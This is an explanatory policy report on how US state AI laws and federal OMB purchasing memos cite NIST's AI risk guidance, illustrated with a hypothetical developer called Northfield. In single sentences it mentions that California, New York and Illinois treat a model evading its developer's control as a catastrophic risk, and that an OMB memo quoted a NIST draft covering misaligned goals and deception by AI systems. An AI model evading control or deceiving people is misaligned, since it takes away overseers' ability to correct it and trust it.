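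Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave the AI RMF a larger role. The act covered companies that use AI for important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that these companies had to use reasonable care and could demonstrate it by maintaining a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF. LawFuel lists a program aligned with the AI RMF or ISO 42001 among the act's duties.

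None of this applied. After an earlier delay, the act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). The state's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement, and the court ordered him not to enforce the act until 14 days after it ruled on the injunction xAI planned to request.

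On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that replaces the Colorado AI Act and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that legislators dropped the duties on risk management and impact assessment. Companies will instead have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision, explain unfavorable results, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The court's order also covers the new law, so xAI's lawsuit could still delay enforcement.

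### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

The third route applies only to the largest developers. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

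The act doesn't name NIST or require anyone to adopt a particular standard. In a summary, the Governor of California (2025) makes the duty sound stronger, as a duty to describe how a company "has incorporated" standards. Under the act's wording, Northfield could probably comply by writing that it had studied the misuse guidance and preferred its own methods.

Northfield is, however, bound by what it does promise, because a large developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If Northfield writes that it red-teams its safeguards before every major release, as the misuse guidance recommends, and then skips the exercise for one model, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Northfield turned NIST's recommendation into an obligation by putting it in the framework. A cautious lawyer might advise the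 company to promise less, which may be one reason the leading developers refer to NIST only briefly and in general terms.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same subject. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million each. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert, adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. The office might clarify through such rules how much detail is enough.

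The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, has nearly the same wording on standards as California's law, but adds an annual independent audit. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and reports whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the act's duties on frameworks and disclosure. As in Texas, the test is substantial compliance, but in Illinois an auditor with technical expertise will have assessed it before a judge has to.

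In all three states, officials can also designate federal guidance as a substitute for some state duties. In California and New York, this applies to reporting serious safety incidents. A developer can declare that it will follow the designated document instead of the state's reporting rules, but it then violates state law if it fails to meet the document's standards. Illinois extends this substitution to duties on reducing catastrophic risk and on independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

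Designation by a state would be the most direct way to make NIST guidance on advanced models binding, but the misuse guidance is a poor candidate. States may designate only documents that are about as strict as their own rules, or stricter. The misuse guidance sets no deadline for reporting an incident, while California allows 15 days and the other two states allow 72 hours. NIST's newer work on AI incidents is closer to what these states need.

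A developer that fully followed both July 2024 NIST documents would still need to do more to comply with these laws. All three states count a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophic risk, and neither document covers that possibility.

The state laws also measure added risk differently from the misuse guidance. They exclude information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Suppose Northfield's model gives dangerous instructions that appear in no book or website, but a competitor's model gives them too. Northfield could conclude under the guidance that its model adds almost no risk, but it couldn't use the competitor's model to claim the exclusion in the state laws.

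### If NIST changes the document

Laws in Texas and Montana refer to the newest version of a NIST document. This keeps the laws up to date without further votes, but also lets federal officials change what counts as compliance with state law. The governor signed the Texas act on June 22, 2025, a month before the White House told NIST to remove certain subjects from the AI RMF.

If NIST deleted the risk of harmful bias from the Profile, discrimination would remain illegal in Texas because the act itself prohibits it. But Northfield could then "substantially comply" with the Profile without testing its rental program for bias, so the defense would become easier to use in the kind of case where testing matters most.

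The timing could also cause a dispute. Northfield's reviewer found the instruction in May 2026. If NIST published a new version in 2027 and the trial took place in 2028, the "most recent version" could mean the one current at the time of the violation, its discovery or the trial. The act doesn't specify which. A court would probably choose one of the earlier dates, because it would seem unfair to judge a company by a document that didn't exist when it acted. Northfield should still keep dated copies of the guidance.

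Renaming a risk would matter less than deleting one, because a company could match the old heading to the new one. If NIST renamed the document, for instance to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the title quoted in the Texas act would no longer match it. A court would probably accept an obvious successor. If it didn't, the company could argue that the renamed document was "another" recognized framework.

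Montana's duty would change even less. A power company would have to consider NIST's latest framework, but its own policy could still cover the subjects NIST had deleted.

The general wording of the California, New York and Illinois laws avoids the problem of versions, but it lets a developer choose which standards to discuss.

### No ruling so far

As of early December 2026, no court or attorney general appears to have publicly applied any of these laws' references to NIST or national standards. The Colorado court's order came closest, but it stopped enforcement without ruling on the AI RMF.

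Much of this is due to timing. New York's law and the main duties in Illinois have not taken effect. In Texas, the attorney general had until September 1, 2026, to open the online complaint system. Even if it opened that day and the attorney general acted on a complaint immediately, the 60-day waiting period would have lasted until the end of October. If a company cures its violation during that period, a judge will not have to interpret "substantially complies".

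### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws through executive action, the courts and Congress. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order with this aim, which President Trump signed shortly before New York enacted its law. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. The Justice Department sought such a ruling when it took part in the Colorado case.

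U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on June 4, 2026, that would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would threaten the laws in California, New York and Illinois most directly. Montana's law and much of the Texas act cover the use of AI, so they would be less exposed.

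In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and Congress may have changed direction. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer, describes three major proposals on advanced AI, including one by Trahan, none of which would override stronger state laws.

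California and Texas have prepared for federal law to override their own. California's legislators included a clause in SB 53 that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. The Texas governor wrote, in a statement filed with the Texas Legislature's act, that he would tell agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law prohibited state enforcement. Companies in Texas could then lose the defense, but they would no longer need it if the state had stopped enforcing the prohibitions.

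State laws have meanwhile converged without action by Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws on large developers as a de facto national standard. OpenAI has endorsed this approach and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### Real work or paperwork?

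Looking for problems can be legally dangerous. If Northfield had never reviewed its rental program, there would be no dated report showing what the company knew in May. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns of a similar danger with audits, since a report that exposes weaknesses can help regulators find violations and become evidence in a lawsuit. A defense for companies that find their own violations reduces this danger. The Texas version is better designed than one that simply rewards having a policy, because someone in the company must have discovered a violation.

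Such a defense can also interest organizations that would otherwise ignore the Profile. A small company's lawyer may care little about a voluntary NIST publication, but will pay attention if it could help defeat a $200,000 penalty.

The opposing argument is that companies will do whatever creates the most evidence with the least effort. Some of the Profile's actions take much more work than others, so a company that expects a court to count them will choose the easiest. It can also pick the least demanding of the recognized frameworks. The Texas act doesn't require the internal review to be thorough, so a company could run a superficial one for years and still benefit if it happened to find the violation.

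Compliance seems more likely to become mere paperwork in Texas than in Illinois, where an outside auditor has to look at what a developer did. But according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the technology industry group TechNet objected that Illinois's auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. A finished version of the misuse guidance could have given auditors a common starting point, though they would still have had no threshold for acceptable risk. Without a threshold, an auditor can confirm that a developer met its commitments even if those commitments were weak.

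Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes letting federal agencies set and enforce formal standards for companies, including minimum safety measures. This would address companies' weak promises, but the agencies would have to specify tests and limits that NIST left open in both documents.

Until then, a Texas judge could ask a company what it had changed because of its reviews. Northfield could cite the instruction it removed in May, five months before anyone complained. A company with many written policies but no such example would have a much weaker claim to the defense.

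## How have federal purchasing rules and contracts used the guidance?

A federal agency can make NIST's voluntary guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. In September 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, told agencies to require test results when they bought general-purpose generative AI. It also encouraged them to use risk categories from the Generative AI Profile. OMB replaced those rules in April 2025, 11 days after they took effect. Under the replacement, agencies still test the AI they buy, but OMB no longer refers them to NIST.

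### From a memo to a contract

OMB memos require agencies to put certain terms into their solicitations (requests for bids) and contracts. Those terms bind a supplier only once they are in its contract. OMB wrote in its 2024 purchasing memo that the memo governs agencies' own purchases and creates no obligations for contractors.

Suppose Northfield sells a writing and research assistant to a federal department. OMB requires the department to get red-team results, but the department forgets to put this in the contract. The department has broken OMB's rules, and Northfield doesn't have to provide the results. If the contract does require them and Northfield doesn't deliver them, the department can treat this as a breach.

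Five memos matter here.

| Memo | Date | NIST's AI guidance | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 | March 2024 | AI RMF; "relevant NIST standards" under Biden's order | Encouraged |
| M-24-18 | September 2024 | AI RMF; Generative AI Profile | Suggested as sources; use of nine Profile risks encouraged |
| M-25-21 | April 2025 | Earlier encouragement to use the AI RMF removed | None |
| M-25-22 | April 2025 | Not mentioned | None |
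| M-26-04 | December 2025 | Required contract terms rest on the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles" | The principles are mandatory |

The first four don't cover AI that is part of a national security system, so the buyers who worry most about weapons and cyberattacks often follow other rules.

### What OMB asked for in 2024

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, came out four months before either NIST document. It set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and encouraged agencies to fill any gaps with other good practices, such as those in the AI RMF. It also encouraged agencies to include risk management terms in contracts for generative AI, "particularly for dual-use foundation models". These terms could require red-team results and incorporate NIST standards defined under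 section 4.1(a) of Biden's executive order.

Both the Profile and the misuse guidance come from section 4.1(a), so OMB was recommending documents that NIST hadn't published yet. This was a very indirect way to bring the misuse guidance into contracts. A cautious purchasing officer might also have doubted that it counted as a standard, since NIST calls it guidance and never finished it.

OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, was more specific. Its strictest terms on generative AI applied to tools that an agency buys for general use across several of its offices, like Northfield's assistant. The instructions varied in strength:

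| What the agency should do | OMB's wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Have the supplier document its tests, red-teaming results and fixes | "must include contractual requirements" | Requirement |
| Have those documents cover nine risks from the Profile | "encouraged to require" | Suggestion |
| Consult the Profile when identifying risks | "may find it helpful" | Mention in a footnote |

The Profile itself was therefore never mandatory, but an agency that took the suggestion would have required its suppliers to provide evidence on nine of NIST's twelve risks. OMB left out environmental impacts, information integrity, and value chain and component integration. It dealt with some of this elsewhere in the memo, for instance by requiring suppliers to make realistic AI-generated images, audio and video identifiable.

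OMB took the nine names from NIST's April 2024 draft and linked to it in a footnote, although the final Profile had been out for two months. Probably through an accident of timing, OMB also quoted the draft's definition of human-AI configuration, which still covered misaligned goals and deception by AI systems. An agency following OMB's memo could therefore have asked Northfield for tests related to loss of control, while an agency following the final Profile would have found no category covering that risk.

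### What Northfield would have had to submit

Under such a contract, Northfield would have submitted the results of pre-release and ongoing tests, the results of red-teaming (including any by outsiders), and an explanation of how it had fixed the problems found. OMB wanted enough detail for the agency to understand the technical basis for the conclusions and, where feasible, reproduce the results.

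The purchasing rule would have required Northfield to do more than claim that its practices were "consistent with NIST guidance." For confabulation, for example, Northfield would have had to state how many answers it checked, how it chose them and what it counted as false. In this respect, the rule required more than the Profile did.

OMB set no passing score, however. Northfield could have reported that 8 percent of the assistant's answers contained invented facts and still met the documentation requirement. The department would have had to decide whether that was too many. Because it had to compare the performance, cost, safety and security of the available products, Northfield could have lost the sale over a poor result.

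Agencies could also accept the U.S. AI Safety Institute's test documents as part of the evidence. A supplier of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have used the institute's joint report on that model as evidence on biological and cybersecurity risks, but would have needed other tests for confabulation and data privacy, which the report didn't cover.

OMB was able to give more specific instructions for face recognition because NIST runs a testing program for it. OMB told agencies to have suppliers submit their systems to NIST for evaluation where practicable. For generative AI, NIST had published a list of risks but offered no comparable test that every supplier could take.

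### Eleven days in force

OMB gave agencies 180 days before the general contract terms applied. Covington's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2024) describes the memo as carrying out part of Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked during those 180 days. The terms took effect on March 23, 2025, and OMB replaced the memo on April 3.

The testing terms applied to new contracts only if the solicitation was issued on or after March 23. An agency that issued one that day would probably have chosen a supplier only after the memo was no longer in effect. Renewals could have come under the terms sooner, but only if an agency exercised its option during those 11 days. Few suppliers, if any, can have produced test results because of this rule.

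Contracts for AI that affected rights or safety had an earlier deadline, December 1, 2024. Their terms required information for monitoring the system's performance and risks, but not documents on the nine risks from the Profile.

The replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, had its own 180-day waiting period. According to Ropes & Gray's *White House Issues Guidance on Use and Procurement of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the memo applied to contracts from October 1, 2025. So for about six months, neither memo's terms applied to new solicitations, although agencies could still write their own terms.

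### What disappeared in 2025, and what grew

The law firm Ropes & Gray saw the 2025 memos as a possible departure from NIST's standards. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasizes how much stayed the same. Both readings are defensible, because OMB kept much of the structure of the earlier rules but removed the references to NIST.

In 2024, OMB described its minimum practices as an initial baseline, recommended the AI RMF for filling gaps, and encouraged agencies to develop practices of their own. M-25-21, the 2025 memo on agencies' own use of AI, keeps the baseline and the encouragement but no longer recommends the AI RMF. The memo's text is reproduced in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

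The purchasing memo changed more.

| Subject | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's red-team results | Required for general-use generative AI | Not mentioned |
| Identifying realistic AI-generated media | Required for general-use generative AI | Not mentioned |
| Reporting serious AI incidents | Within 72 hours or another timely period, for uses affecting rights or safety | Not mentioned |
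| Agency's ability to test the system regularly | Required for uses affecting rights or safety | Required in AI contracts generally, where applicable |
| Sharing information about tests | Contracts may not stop agencies from disclosing their methods and results | Contracts may not stop agencies from disclosing the supplier's methods and results internally |

Agencies lost a right to the supplier's red-team results but gained broader rights to run their own tests. Under M-25-22, they must test competing products before choosing one, to the greatest extent practicable. For independent evaluations during the contract, they must use their own data, which should resemble the data in everyday use and be inaccessible to the supplier.

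A buyer's own test could be more useful than a thick file from the supplier. Suppose Northfield reports that its assistant summarizes documents correctly 98 percent of the time. The department tries it on 400 of its own documents, and 364 of the summaries, or 91 percent, are correct. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 88 to 94 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Northfield may have tested the assistant on easier documents. OMB encourages agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before installing a new version, so the department could refuse an update until the new version scored at least 95 percent.

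But a department that tests whether a product suits its work has little reason to test for misuse. Northfield's assistant could write excellent summaries and also help a stranger break into a hospital's network. The department's employees are unlikely to use it that way, and the harm would fall on someone else. In 2024, OMB used the government's buying power to obtain evidence about such dangers by asking for documents on CBRN information and cybersecurity, but its 2025 purchasing memo has no such request.

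Agencies may still ask for this evidence and cite the Profile. The Federation of American Scientists describes the 2025 approach to agencies' use of AI as more flexible and agency-driven. It also found that agencies and suppliers can struggle to follow AI guidance on top of ordinary purchasing rules. Few purchasing officers are likely to use another optional document on their own initiative.

### Contract terms on "unbiased" AI

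In December 2025, OMB was still imposing contract terms on AI suppliers. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, requires every new solicitation or order for a large language model to include terms on complying with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, according to Government Executive (2025).

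Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that the memo provides for ending a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation of the required terms. Agencies must also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, before using an option to extend those contracts. The memo expires on December 11, 2027.

The minimum evidence is modest by comparison. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) and Crowell & Moring describe four items:

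- a policy on acceptable and unacceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card that summarizes the training, the risks and safeguards, and scores on benchmarks;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency may ask a supplier for more information, depending on how it plans to use the model. But Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that OMB told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. Agencies are supposed to seek enough information to assess how the supplier manages risk. Without the weights, an agency depends mostly on black-box tests and on what the supplier tells it.

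The minimum under M-26-04 includes some test results, in the form of benchmark scores. But a developer that already publishes system cards could meet much of the minimum with documents on its website, and those cards might contain nothing on red-teaming for weapons or cyberattacks. M-26-04 also uses "bias" differently from the Profile. NIST's category includes models that work less well for some groups of people, such as speakers of other languages, while OMB's principles concern accuracy and political ideology. A supplier could therefore meet an agency's requirements on ideology without having run the discrimination tests that NIST names.

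### Do any contracts cite the Profile?

Little public evidence exists about individual contracts. There is no well-documented case of a federal contract requiring a supplier to follow the Generative AI Profile or the misuse guidance, or of a supplier losing a sale or changing a product because of either document.

In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) passed OMB's rules on to its purchasing staff in an acquisition letter on the unbiased AI principles. The letter's references include three OMB memos and NIST's SP 800-59, a guide to deciding whether a computer system is a national security system. That guide helps staff work out which rules apply to a purchase, but it does not cover model testing.

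Better evidence is hard to obtain because much of the record is secret. Solicitations are often public, but suppliers' test reports and agencies' reasons for rejecting a bid usually aren't. In M-25-22, OMB told the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, to build an online collection of AI purchasing tools. It may include standard contract clauses, but only the executive branch can use it. Because the protection for sharing test results is narrower, a contract can now keep an agency from publishing what it learned.

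Some indirect evidence could still appear. Under M-25-21, agencies must stop using a high-impact AI system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, and they must generally publish summaries of any waivers they grant. A summary might show that an agency abandoned a product after a failed test, but it would connect that decision to NIST only if the agency explained where it got the test.

Even less is public about private contracts and insurance. Greenberg Traurig's 2024 warning about insurance risks doesn't show that any insurer has written the Profile into a policy. Companies rarely publish their contracts with software suppliers, so a bank or hospital could require a supplier to follow the Profile without outsiders knowing.

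The effect of a contract that cited the Generative AI Profile would depend largely on its wording. If a hospital required its supplier to "follow the Generative AI Profile", the supplier could agree without changing anything, because all 212 actions are optional. The hospital could instead set a test that the supplier could fail, by starting from MS-2.5-003, the action on checking sources, and adding the details NIST left open. For example, the contract could require the supplier to test 1,000 summaries of the hospital's own records every quarter, have two doctors check each summary against its source, and withdraw any version that invented a diagnosis in more than two of them.
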